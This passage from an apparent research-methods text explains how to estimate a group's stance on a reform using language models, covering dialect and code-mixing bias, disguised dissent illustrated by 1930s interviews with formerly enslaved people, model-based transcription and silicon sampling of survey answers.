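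*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on 260 statements in four varieties of English. The models were more likely to attach negative adjectives to people who wrote in African American English or Nigerian Pidgin than to people who said the same thing in standard American English. The average effects were small, only modestly larger than the effects of changing trivial details such as a favourite colour. Both varieties were also much harder for the models to predict. For Pidgin, opposite adjectives such as "loud" and "quiet" became more likely together, which looks more like confusion than a consistent prejudice. Such confusion could cause stance-labelling errors in either direction.

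### How recent models handle mixed text

Recent models read text that mixes languages fairly well, but less well than English. *CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025) tested models on 18 languages. On general knowledge questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86% in English, 82% in mixed Hindi and English, and 71% in mixed Tamil and English. Its score did not drop in mixed Spanish and English. A model's accuracy on one pair of languages is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

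A newer benchmark uses only Roman letters, as the Maravel worker did. For *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) took seven tasks, including sentiment analysis and mathematics, and mixed English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil at three levels of intensity. Average accuracy, in percentages, was:

| Model | English | Light mixing | Heavy mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.2 |
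| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.1 |

Most of the loss came with light mixing, so a researcher can't assume that models handle a post with only a few Hindi words as well as one entirely in English. Models did best on Hindi and worst on Gujarati. They were most consistent on sentiment, but most scored below 50% at detecting toxic language. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 7% to 8% but barely changed the gap between English and mixed text.

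Neither benchmark tests stance, and much of the mixed text in both is artificial. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss features of real writing, such as mixing within a single word. Models may therefore do worse on real workers' posts than on these tests. But stance labelling is more like sentiment analysis than mathematics, so the average across all seven tasks may exaggerate the difficulty.

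### Keeping mixed text and correcting for errors

The simplest remedy is to collect posts without a language filter. Search terms should cover each language and common spellings. Atienza-Barthelemy and colleagues, for example, included both "independencia" and "independència". Members of the group can suggest terms that an outsider would not know. The researcher can then give the model the original post, adding a translation if that improves accuracy on the test set.

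Members who use the same mixture of languages should label the test set. Even fluent speakers can disagree on labels. The two bilingual linguists who labelled tweets for Rudra and colleagues agreed on only 68% of them.

The researcher also needs separate error rates for each language variety. In the example above, suppose that the model finds 90% of supporters in the majority language and wrongly labels 10% of everyone else as supporters. In mixed posts, it finds only 50% of supporters and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else. It will then label 46% of all authors as supporters. Applying the earlier correction for labelling errors in different ways gives:

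| Method | Estimated support |
|---|---|
| Discard mixed posts, then correct | 60% |
| Keep all posts, but use the majority language's error rates throughout | 45% |
| Keep all posts and correct each variety separately | 51% |

Removing the filter is therefore not enough. With the wrong error rates, the estimate goes from nine points too high to six points too low.

If only a tenth of authors mix languages, a random test set of 200 will contain about 20 of them. It is better to add extra mixed-language authors, chosen at random, and then weight each variety by its share of all authors. Authors who post in several languages can form their own category.

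Researchers can divide posts by how much they mix languages, using the *code-mixing index*, which is the share of words outside the post's main language, ignoring names, numbers and other words that belong to neither language. The worker's post has six Hindi words and three English ones, so its index is 3/9, or 0.33. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues counted a comment as heavily mixed at 0.4 or above, so hers would not have qualified.

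Labelled examples in the group's language may be scarce at first. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025) offers 376,000 hand-annotated examples of mixed Hindi and English in both scripts, but few language pairs have anything similar. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues instead used a program trained on English to find mixed comments that called for peace. They then used the Hindi words from those comments to search for similar comments in Hindi. This method found peace messages nearly ten times as efficiently as their baseline.

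The method assumes that both halves of a comment express the same view, but some comments switch from English praise to Hindi complaint. It also favours comments that resemble what the English program already recognises. It is a good way to find examples for a codebook, but the percentage still has to come from a random sample.

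## Dissent voiced indirectly, online and in archives

People under pressure often hide their views, so a researcher can understand every word of a post and still mistake its author's position. A live-in worker whose employer reads her Facebook page may praise the family, joke about her room, or never mention a bill that affects her. Researchers who take such posts at face value make the largest errors about the people with the most to fear. Some of the best evidence comes from the 1930s, when elderly Americans who had been enslaved described slavery differently to Black interviewers than to white ones.

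### Why people hide their views

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott distinguishes what subordinate people say and do in front of those who have power over them (the *public transcript*) from what they say among themselves (the *hidden transcript*).

Berry Clay, who lived in Georgia, told a story of indirect dissent. His father, an overseer, had to punish other enslaved people. He took them into the woods and beat a log while they stood aside and screamed, so anyone listening from the house would have thought he was obeying orders. Clay told this to a Black interviewer, according to Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?*, an article on research by the historian Catherine Stewart.

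Scott also describes speech that falls between the public and hidden transcripts, such as jokes, rumours, songs and folk tales. People use them in front of the powerful to convey a second meaning that they can deny. Such speech matters most for text mining, because people seldom write down a hidden transcript where outsiders can find it.

Scott's argument complicates the idea of adaptive preferences, because someone who seems to have accepted a bad situation may be pretending. But a researcher who counts complaints as dissent and praise as disguised dissent could never find that anyone is content. A claim of disguised dissent, like a claim of adaptive preferences, needs separate evidence, such as the same person speaking differently in safer company.

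The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people deciding what to say in public weigh how their words will affect the outcome, how others will react, and the satisfaction of being honest. One worker's post will hardly affect whether a bill passes, so her choice depends mostly on the other two. The pressure can come from any side, so a worker who opposes the bill may keep quiet or pretend to support it in a union's chat group.

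Kuran also shows why public opinion can change suddenly. Suppose ten workers all privately support a reform. The first will speak up alone, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten will speak. If the second worker becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first will ever speak. Private support is 100% in both cases, but someone counting posts would find ten supporters in the first case and one in the second.

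### Forms of indirect dissent

A live-in worker in Maravel could express discontent indirectly in several ways:

| Form | Example | What a literal reading misses |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | "So generous of madam to let me sleep beside the washing machine." | She is complaining about her room. |
| Euphemism | "Sir gets very friendly when madam travels." | She may be describing harassment. |
| Coded spelling | "Who's coming to the b1ll meeting?" | A keyword search for "bill" will not find the post. |
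| Omission | "My job? Good food, sweet children." | She has left out her pay and hours. |
| Silence | She posts every day, but stops the week the bill is published. | There is no text to label. |

None of these examples shows whether she supports the bill, so the label may still be "unclear" after a reader has decoded the complaint.

People can also refuse to answer by being polite. The novelist and anthropologist Zora Neale Hurston, who collected interviews with formerly enslaved people in Florida, called this "feather-bed resistance". In a 1935 passage that Slate quotes, she wrote that the questioner's probe goes in but "gets smothered under a lot of laughter and pleasantries".

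Stewart finds the same technique in many of the interviews. James Bolton told a white interviewer in Georgia that his master never let an overseer whip anyone. Bolton said the master did all the whipping himself and never drew blood, but he "sho' could burn 'em up with that lash". A listener who wanted to hear about a kind master could take the story as praise, although it describes a man who regularly whipped people.

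Another of Stewart's examples is less certain. In 1937 Josephine Anderson told a white government interviewer about the ghost of a white man who walked beside her until she asked him to leave, because of what people might say. Stewart plausibly reads this as a comment on the interviewer's own unwelcome visit, but the project's folklore editor had asked interviewers to collect such tales, so Anderson may simply have been answering the question. One test would be to check whether people told Black interviewers similar stories about white ghosts just as often. If so, the case for a hidden message would be weaker.

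### How well models detect irony and coded language

Recent models recognise much indirect speech, but they miss a large share of it and also find it where there is none. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested three models on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. Two people had marked every expression that disguised a sensitive meaning, including altered spellings, euphemisms and emoji. With a plain prompt and four examples, the models scored an F1 of 77% to 82% at deciding whether a post contained coded language. Finding the expressions themselves was harder:

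| Model | Coded expressions found, plain prompt | Coded expressions found, prompt describing 11 ways of disguising meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53% | 59% |

The longer prompt also caused more false alarms for GPT-5.4 and Claude. The test measured whether models could locate coded language, which is easier than working out what it means. Many of the codes were also meant to get past automatic moderation. A code that a few dozen workers invent to hide their meaning from their employers is likely to be harder for a model, which may never have seen it.

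Firoozfar and colleagues present their method as useful for content moderation, which shows a risk of this kind of research. People use codes to protect themselves, and a published list of the codes would also help the people they are hiding from. A study of live-in workers can publish its totals without publishing the workers' codes.

Sarcasm is difficult in a different way, because the words may be ordinary. In *SEVADE*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on four older sets of sarcastic and sincere text, and it averaged an F1 of 72%. Their system, in which several copies of GPT-4o look for different signs of sarcasm, reached 78%. Its most common error was to label sincere text sarcastic. For example, it labelled a question from an online argument, "Do you mean someone who was wrong?", as sarcastic, but the human label was "not sarcastic". Newer models may do better, but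 *RAM-SD* (2026) still lists cultural nuance and sensitivity to prompt wording among the main difficulties.

False alarms can easily outnumber real irony, as they can for any rare label, and they may also favour one side. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that flagged a text about sewage as possibly ironic, on the assumption that people want to protect the environment. Models tend to rely on what society regards as common sense, which often gives the right answer but is dangerous in a study of a moral reform. If a model treats every domestic worker as wanting to stop living with her employer, it may label "I'm happy in my room" as ironic and count a sincere opponent as a supporter. A test set therefore needs sincere praise as well as irony, and the researcher should check whether errors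 shift people's recorded stance towards the reform more often than away from it.

Human labels for indirect text can also be wrong. In an example from *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025), a writer says Justice Ginsburg's comments on Trump were no less dignified than similar comments by a conservative judge would be. The official label is "against" Ginsburg, although the sentence could easily be a defence of her, and the paper counts a model's answer of "neutral" as an error.

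### What formerly enslaved people told different interviewers

Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a US government program to employ writers during the Depression, interviewed about 2,300 people who had been enslaved. Most of the interviewers were white Southerners, and some came from the families that had enslaved the people they interviewed.

The interviewees had reason to be careful. They lived under segregation, which the Ku Klux Klan enforced with violence. Many were very poor and thought the interviewer might help them get a pension. Mississippi History Now's *WPA Slave Narratives* quotes Liza McGhee, aged 90, who feared that white people were planning to enslave her again. She told her interviewer she remembered some things but did not want to say anything that would "get me in bondage again".

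The historian Paul Escott read all the interviews in the 1970s and coded them by hand. Among people who spoke to white interviewers, 26% expressed unfavourable attitudes to their former master, compared with 39% of those who spoke to Black interviewers. Among people who rated their food, 72% of those who spoke to white interviewers called it good, compared with 46% of those who spoke to Black interviewers.

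*I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin* (Kambhampati, 2018), an undergraduate statistics thesis at Yale, reports Escott's figures and tests the same idea by computer. Kambhampati counted words related to mistreatment in 1,463 interviews for which the interviewer's race was known, 1,177 by white interviewers and 286 by Black ones. The results are simple averages per interview, although the thesis describes them as adjusted for length. The interviews by Black interviewers were longer, averaging 1,021 words against 741, so the table also gives rates per 1,000 words.

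| Words | White interviewer, per interview | Black interviewer, per interview | White interviewer, per 1,000 words | Black interviewer, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whips, whipped, whipping | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| beat, hurt | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| patrollers (white patrols that policed enslaved people) | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ku Klux Klan | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
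| happy | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Adjusting for length reduces the gap for whipping from nearly three times to about twice, and leaves only a small gap for "beat" and "hurt". It's not obvious which version is better. The adjustment is right if white interviewers wrote down less of what people said, but if people spoke for longer because they felt safer, it removes part of the effect a researcher wants to measure.

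Kambhampati also used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document each group accounts for. In Arkansas, a topic that included "whip" and "patroller" made up an average of 19% of interviews by Black interviewers and 12% of those by white interviewers.

Kambhampati tried to measure feelings towards masters, but the method failed. It took every sentence containing "master" and added up the scores of its words in a *sentiment lexicon*, a list that rates words as positive or negative. The lexicon rated "master" itself as strongly positive, presumably because people now talk about mastering a skill. It rated "free" as negative. The method also ignored negation, so "not happy" counted as positive. Even with "master" left out, the scores showed no significant difference between interviews by Black and white interviewers, although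 Escott had found a clear one by reading the same collection.

Neither study measures stance on slavery itself. A person could remember a master fondly and still be glad of freedom, or hate the master but miss having enough to eat. Jerry Cook, aged 84 and disabled, said he appreciated freedom but was having a harder time than he had in slavery. The Depression therefore distorted these interviews independently of fear.

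### Other explanations for the gap

The share of interviews conducted by Black interviewers varied by state. They conducted 46 of the 50 Florida interviews in Kambhampati's collection, but none of the 177 from North Carolina. If slavery or its aftermath differed between these states, the interviews would differ too, even if everyone spoke freely. Kambhampati therefore repeated the analysis on Arkansas alone, where Black interviewers conducted 161 interviews and white interviewers conducted 574. The gap was larger there, with "beat" and "hurt" appearing 0.94 times per interview with Black interviewers and 0.28 times with white ones, so differences between states cannot explain the whole gap.

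Differences in the questions interviewers asked are harder to rule out. *A Quest for the Truth* (Early, 2023), a history thesis, reports that the folklore editor, John Lomax, sent out twenty questions in April 1937, many about daily life and superstition. The poet Sterling Brown, who edited the project's material on Black Americans, later added ten more on freedom, voting, rebellion and groups such as the Klan. Interviewers did not have to follow either list, and some never asked Brown's questions. If Black interviewers asked about the Klan more often, they would have recorded more about it even if people spoke no more frankly to them than to other interviewers.

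The same problem affects another of Kambhampati's results. In Arkansas, a topic that included "vote" and "farm" took up 19% of the average interview by a white interviewer and 4% by a Black one. Kambhampati suggests that interviewees told white interviewers about life after the war to avoid talking about slavery. But if the white interviewers had asked whether they ever voted, the interviewees may just have been answering that question.

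Spelling may also have exaggerated the gap. White interviewers were more likely to imitate dialect in their spelling, as Bolton's interviewer did with "whup" and "whuppin'". Kambhampati corrected only misspellings that appeared more than 25 times in the collection, so a count of "whipped" could still miss rarer spellings, mostly in interviews by white interviewers.

Nor did anyone assign interviewers at random. They found people by asking around, and a Black interviewer may have gone to different neighbourhoods or had introductions from different people. People may also have told Black interviewers what they thought they wanted to hear. The observed gap therefore combines at least four things:

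*observed gap = difference in candour + difference in who was interviewed + difference in questions + difference in what was written down*

McGhee's explanation of her silence, and similar remarks by others, make it very likely that candour explains a large part of the 39-percentage-point gap. But these figures can't establish that it accounts for exactly 13 points, or any other number.

### Martin Jackson's two interviews

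When one person speaks to two interviewers, differences between the accounts can't be due to differences between interviewees. Martin Jackson of San Antonio, Texas, gave two such interviews. In 1935 A. B. Young, a student at Southern University, a Black college in Louisiana, interviewed him for a project led by the historian John B. Cade. Two years later a white interviewer from the Federal Writers' Project interviewed him.

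Early finds the two accounts so different that Jackson is hard to recognise as the same man. Young wrote a plain summary covering punishments, clothing, amusements and religion. The white interviewer portrayed Jackson as an almost legendary figure who had supposedly served in both the Civil War and the First World War, and remarked on how little dialect he used.

An interviewer's race may predict how frank people are on average, but not what any one person will say. The white interviewer, not Young, recorded Jackson's best-known statement: "Lots of old slaves closes the door before they tell the truth". With the door open, he said, they described kind masters and a rosy life. Jackson added that he had no grudges himself, because his position had been unusual, but that the average enslaved person had suffered cruelly. His label therefore depends on whether the target is his own treatment or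 slavery in general.

Cade's project was meant to refute the claim that enslaved people had been contented. In the first round, in 1929, students interviewed 82 people, and Cade reported that all of them preferred freedom. This is strong evidence against the claim, but nobody can check his summary because a fire destroyed the transcripts.

### Editing and survival

Archives may leave out some of what people said. In the early 1970s the Library of Congress had only 174 pages of interviews from Mississippi. Doggett's *Oral History of Slavery* recounts that staff at the state archives found nearly 2,000 more after the historian George Rawick pointed out that there must have been others. According to Mississippi History Now, state officials had held back interviews in which people spoke bluntly about cruelty. Anyone who mined only the Library of Congress collection would have seen about 8% of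 the Mississippi pages, and the missing pages were not a random sample.

Editors also cut passages from interviews that they did send. Pet Franks's account in the Washington collection lacks two stories that survive in Mississippi. In one, a man with almost no clothes comes to the door on a freezing night and later dies. In the other, Franks meets a man whose hands and feet had been nailed to a board for two days by his master, because the master had heard that he would be glad if the Union army won. The second cut removed a record of an enslaved man's stance on the war and his punishment for it.

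Hampton, in *‘Lawdy! I was sho’ happy when I was a slave!’*, finds heavy-handed editing of the Mississippi interviews at state and federal level. Some of the editing changed how people sounded, and Doggett found dialect that appeared only in later drafts. Henry Alsberg, the project's director, had asked interviewers not to write "wuz" for "was", with little effect. Tilton (2019), in *Race and Place*, argues that the dialect marked the speakers as poor, Black and Southern. A language model may respond to these spellings as it does to real dialect, although an editor may have invented them.

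Work by Black interviewers faced extra scrutiny. In Virginia, Henrietta King told Roscoe Lewis, who led the state's Black interviewers, that when she was a child, her mistress had crushed her jaw for taking some candy. The white state director refused to believe this account until she visited King, who looked as Lewis had described and told her nearly the same story. The director still had an all-white staff check everything the Black interviewers wrote.

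Whose testimony survives also depends on age and literacy. The people in the 1930s interviews were 85 on average, and most had known slavery only as children. Almost everyone who had worked in the fields for decades before emancipation had died by then. Earlier written accounts can't replace their testimony, because about 90% of enslaved people could not read or write in 1865. For much of the twentieth century, historians relied on planters' papers instead.

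### Reading and searching old text

Researchers must also convert old documents into searchable text. The usual software, *optical character recognition* (OCR), often fails on handwriting and faded print. Kambhampati avoided the Library of Congress's automatic transcriptions because volunteers had produced much better ones by hand.

Language models can now read many documents that ordinary OCR cannot. *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a project on vehicle-registration tables in which a model cut serious errors from about 40% to under 1%. But the remaining errors may be harder to notice, because OCR tends to turn an unreadable word into obvious nonsense, whereas a language model may replace it with a word that fits the sentence. Ferrara warns that models attempt almost any task and sound confident when they are wrong. In an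 archive of dissent, a model that read a faded "not content" as "most content" would reverse the author's position with no sign of a mistake. Comparing a random sample of transcriptions with the original pages would show how often this happens.

Human copying goes wrong as well. Kambhampati places Martin Jackson in Virginia, and Mississippi History Now calls him Martin Johnson.

Even once the text is readable, a search has to include the words people used at the time. "Rape" appears only once in Kambhampati's 1,463 interviews, and a search for that word alone would miss interviewees who talked about masters "breeding" enslaved people. "Breeding" appeared about three times as often per interview when the interviewer was Black. In Cade's interviews, women described their enslavers' assaults in some detail. A researcher can find such terms by first reading a random sample of the documents, then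 check whether each term kept the same meaning throughout the period.

### Labelling interviews about Japanese American incarceration

During the Second World War, the US government forced Japanese Americans from their homes and imprisoned them in camps. Their testimony later helped win the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, which gave survivors an apology and compensation. *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (Cherukuri, Moses and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label interviews with survivors.

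A specialist and other team members first labelled 558 sentences from 15 interviewees. Each sentence received one of six topics, such as life in the camps or military service, and a positive, neutral or negative sentiment. The researchers then tried several prompts on three models. The best F1 scores for each were:

| Model | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 88.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 85.0% | 82.9% |
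| Qwen 2.5 | 83.7% | 82.7% |

These scores are good for models that are now old, and far better than any Kambhampati got by adding up word scores. The researchers then used the best prompts to label 92,191 sentences from 1,002 interviews, but accuracy on this full collection may be lower. The test sentences came from 15 people, and an annotator had selected the sentences for clarity and relevance. The researchers also chose the prompts by their scores on the same sentences.

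Working sentence by sentence also makes indirect speech harder to interpret. Cherukuri and colleagues note that the interviewees often show little emotion and convey meaning implicitly, but removed the interviewers' questions before labelling. "We managed" could be a neutral reply to a question about cooking or a very restrained reply to one about losing a farm.

The labels also measure tone and topic rather than stance. To estimate how many interviewees supported compensation, a researcher would have to choose a target sentence, such as "The government should pay each survivor", and label everything each person said about it. Many interviewees probably said nothing about compensation because nobody asked them.

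### Comparing audiences

Audience affects what people say, so researchers should record it for every text. For a post, they should note who could read it and whether the author used a real name. For an interview, they should note who asked the questions, what the questions were, and which draft survives. They can then compare texts from the same place and period that answer the same question, and report the results for each audience separately.

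Pooling the interviews hides the effect of the interviewer's race. In Escott's figures, 26% of respondents expressed unfavourable attitudes to their master to white interviewers, and 39% did so to Black interviewers. If Black interviewers conducted a fifth of the interviews, the combined figure is 29%, close to the figure for white interviewers alone. Weighting by age or state would not help, because it would not change the cautious answers themselves. Even 39% may be too low, since a Black interviewer was still a stranger working for the government.

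Comparing the same people in two settings is better still. Suppose that 100 live-in workers in Maravel let a researcher read both their public posts, which employers can see, and their messages in a closed workers' group:

| Position on the bill | Public posts | Closed group |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 20 | 45 |
| Oppose | 30 | 35 |
| None stated | 50 | 20 |

Of the 50 people who took no position in public, 23 supported the bill in the closed group, 7 opposed it and 20 still took no position. Two people who opposed the bill in public supported it in the closed group. So employers' attention mainly silenced supporters, and a researcher who had only the public posts would have thought the bill was unpopular.

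Members of the closed group may also feel pressure to hide their views. If union organisers read the messages, a few of the 45 supporters could be opponents avoiding an argument. Polling methods that conceal each person's answer to a sensitive question can help show which setting reflects people's views more accurately.

### Silence as missing data

The public posts in this example give very different estimates of support, depending on how the researcher treats the 50 workers who took no position:

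| Treatment of silence | Support for the bill |
|---|---|
| Count silent workers as content with things as they are | 20% |
| Leave them out | 40% |
| Treat their positions as unknown | 20% to 70% |

The first treatment assumes silence means consent, which is least plausible where speaking is dangerous. Leaving silent workers out assumes they would divide the same way as those who spoke. In the closed group, 77% of the previously silent workers who gave a view supported the bill, compared with 40% of those who had taken a position in public.

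Only the third requires no guessing. Its range is wide but includes the closed group's result of 45% to 65% support. However, it assumes that everyone who took a public position meant it. Counting the two public opponents who privately supported the bill as supporters would raise the top of the range to 72%.

Silence can be informative if the researcher knows when it began. Suppose workers who often discussed their hours stop doing so the week after an employer dismisses someone for a post. This suggests fear but doesn't show which side they are on. The same applies to people who refused an interviewer outright. Rhoda Hunt of Mississippi said her conscience told her to keep her "mouth shet" and let the dead rest. She belongs in the count of people interviewed, with her view of slavery recorded as unknown.

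## Simulating the group's survey answers with a language model

A researcher who has only posts or archives can learn little about people who kept their views to themselves. Silicon sampling seems to avoid this limitation, because a language model will produce an answer for anyone the researcher can describe, including a worker who has never been online. In tests, simulations have often come close to the overall results of familiar surveys, but they have been much worse at predicting individuals' answers. There is little evidence that they can measure a small group's support for a new reform.

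### The procedure

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. The people whose writing trained GPT-3 were not a cross-section of any population, so simply asking it how people vote would give a skewed result. Argyle and colleagues instead took descriptions of people from representative surveys and had the model answer once for each person. For a group such as Maravel's live-in workers, the steps are:

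1. List the kinds of people in the group and the share of the group that each makes up, using a census, permit records or an earlier survey.
2. Write a profile for each kind of person.
3. Put each profile in a prompt with the exact survey question and answer options.
4. Record the model's answer, or the probability it gives for each option.
5. Multiply each profile's result by its share of the group and add up the products.

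Silicon sampling is also poststratification, but with a language model in place of the regression. The regression estimates each cell's level of support from what members wrote or answered. The language model's estimate comes from its training text, so the counts in step 1 may be the only data from real members.

A prompt for one profile could read:

> Consider a live-in domestic worker in Maravel with this profile:
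>
> Age: 34. Sex: female. Born: abroad. Work permit: none. Years in live-in work: six. Children: two, living with their grandmother.
>
> Estimate the probability that this person would choose each answer to the question below.
>
> "From January 2028, employers in Maravel should have to stop housing domestic workers in their own homes and pay them a housing allowance of 300 crowns a month instead."
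>
> Strongly support / somewhat support / neither / somewhat oppose / strongly oppose / no opinion
>
> The probabilities must add up to 100%. Give only the six numbers.

Researchers usually reset the model after each prompt so that one simulated person's answers cannot influence the next person's. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares this method with simulating a large number of respondents in one prompt.

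Many studies ask for a single answer instead of probabilities, which can badly distort the total. In a test from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the same answer all 200 times when asked for one answer at a time. Asked for the whole distribution, the same model correctly put it at 70% to 30%. Suppose that live-in workers fall into three profiles, and that opposition is the likeliest answer for those born in Maravel:

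| Profile | Share of workers | Probability of support | Added to total, using probabilities | Added to total, using the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad, under 35 | 50% | 58% | 29 | 50 |
| Born abroad, 35 or over | 30% | 60% | 18 | 30 |
| Born in Maravel | 20% | 35% | 7 | 0 |
| **Estimated support** | | | **54%** | **80%** |

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared the two kinds of prompt on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They measured the gap between simulated and real answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different). Asking for probabilities cut the gap from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02. But small models often failed to return usable probabilities. On questions with long numerical scales, 85% of the smallest model's output was unreadable. Researchers should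 therefore report how many answers they lost this way.

Adding more simulated workers does not make the estimate more accurate. With 10,000 of them, the usual formula gives a margin of error of one percentage point, but that margin only describes how precisely the researcher has measured the model's output, and real workers' support could still be 20 points away.

### What each version needs from real members

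Argyle and colleagues created one simulated person for each real participant in several American surveys. They wrote each profile in the first person ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"), using only basic facts such as age, race, income and political affiliation. In one test, the real participants and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe supporters of a political party. Judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. This shows that the simulated answers were plausible, which is a much easier standard than correctly estimating the percentage of a group that gives each survey answer. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that the method could simulate a specific individual.

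Later versions use more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 American adults about their life stories and their views on society, for about two hours each. The researchers then put each transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, into a prompt and instructed a model to answer as that person.

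Researchers can also build a digital twin from a person's earlier survey answers. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of more than 2,000 Americans who had each spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other traits.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on real people's answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for studies it had not seen were 36% closer to the real distributions of answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that other researchers also got better results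 by training models on international surveys.

| Version | Information the model receives | What real people must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | Age, sex, region and similar facts | Nothing beyond a count of who is in the group |
| Interview-based agent | A transcript | About two hours of conversation each |
| Digital twin from a survey | Earlier answers | Up to several hundred answers each |
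| Fine-tuned model | Many people's answers, as training data | Thousands of answers, though not necessarily from the group |

The richer versions require interviews, which weakens the main reason for simulating anyone. A researcher who gets 200 randomly chosen live-in workers to sit for two-hour interviews could spend another minute asking each what they think of the bill. The simulations become useful when new questions arise later. If legislators cut the housing allowance the night before a vote, for example, the researcher could ask simulations of workers interviewed months earlier about the amended bill. Park and colleagues also recommend rich interviews mainly for simulations that will serve many purposes. Interviews leave out workers who refuse to take part, so only the demographic and fine-tuned versions can claim to cover the people missing from every other source.

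Inventing hobbies or a family history to make demographic profiles more lifelike could inflate support for a reform. Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, reports that richer persona descriptions made simulated opinion more progressive. Details from real people seem safer, since Park and colleagues found almost no political lean in simulations based on interviews and survey answers.

### Evidence in favour of the method

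Park and colleagues tested their simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. They removed the question being predicted from the information the model received, and asked the real participants the same questions again two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for every simulation below except the fine-tuned one, which uses a smaller open model.

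| Information about each person | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| None (always choosing the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic profiles were only about one percentage point more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. Those from interviews were ten points more accurate, and combining interviews with survey answers closed about a third of the remaining gap to how consistently people repeated their own answers. This is strong evidence that a model can use what a person says about their life to predict their other opinions. The model reached 67.1% accuracy even with a fifth of the interview.

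Reports of this research often give a more flattering figure. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, repeats an earlier result that interview-based agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. On the same scale, always choosing the most common answer would score about 75% (59.3/79.5) in the current data.

There are also reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to a group such as live-in workers. Only 2.3% of the participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, and all the interviews were in English. The fine-tuned model had also trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting, and no such answers exist for a new bill. Three of the researchers later founded a company that develops simulations of people, though they had already designed the study and collected the data.

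The other main evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly show people different messages and compare their answers. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 such experiments, and the simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, making the predictions at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation remained high for experiments still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model could not simply have recalled the results.

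But according to the economist Steve Bickley, the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones. In five experiments, Park and colleagues found that the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large when the simulations used interviews and survey answers, and 8.2 times too large when they used only demographics. So simulations are better at ranking messages than at measuring the size of their effects.

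Even a perfect ranking of a bill's versions would not show how much support each one has. Suppose that including the housing allowance raises workers' support for the Maravel bill from 35% to 45%. A simulation that estimates a rise from 40% to 60% would rank the two versions correctly but wrongly show that most workers support the bill with the allowance. Legislators could use such a simulation to decide which versions to test on real workers, but not to claim that either version has majority support.

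### Tests against simpler methods

Digital twins have done less well on unfamiliar questions. Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies, many of them newly designed, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and news consumption. They gave the same questions to the human panel and to the twins, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and compared 164 outcomes.

The twins' answers were 75% accurate on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but random answers scored 63%. Adding the 500 earlier answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics alone. It did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts, which shows how well the twins captured differences between people, but that correlation was still only about 0.2. A standard machine-learning program needed about 180 people's answers to each new question to reach the same correlation.

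The average matters most for measuring endorsement. The twins' average answer differed from the humans' by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. On a yes-or-no question that divides a group evenly, that difference is about 18 percentage points. If the 180 answers that the machine-learning program needs came from a random sample, they would give an estimate of support within about seven points without any simulation.

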